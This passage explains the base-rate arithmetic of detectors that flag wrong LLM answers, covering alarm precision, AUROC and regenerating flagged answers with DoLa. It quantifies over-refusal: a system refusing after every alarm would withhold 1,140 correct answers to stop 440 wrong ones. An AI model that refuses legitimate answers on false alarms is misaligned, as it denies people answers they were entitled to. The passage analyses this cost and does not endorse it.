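The detector is still useful, because only 0.7% of the answers it clears are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. But a system that refused to answer after every alarm would withhold 1,140 right answers to stop 440 wrong ones. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to clear about 95% of right answers while still catching 88% of errors.

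The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on the model's error rate. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, roughly a quarter of the answers Claude Fable 5.1 gave were wrong. At that rate, about 70% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

Few of the detectors are as good as the one in this example. If the risk scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 88% of wrong answers and clears 88% of right ones has an AUROC of about 0.95. The best AUROC for LLaMA's associated errors is 0.69, which under the same assumption corresponds to catching about 64% of them and clearing about 64% of right answers. If 5% of answers were wrong and all the errors were of this kind, only about 8% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

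False alarms do less harm if the system generates a second answer instead of refusing. Suresh and colleagues generated a new answer with DoLa whenever their detector flagged the first one. The share of answers without errors was on average 11.7% higher than with ordinary decoding, and 4.7% higher than with DoLa used for every question. A detector can therefore improve the answers even if most of its alarms are false, as long as the second attempt doesn't turn too many correct answers into wrong ones.
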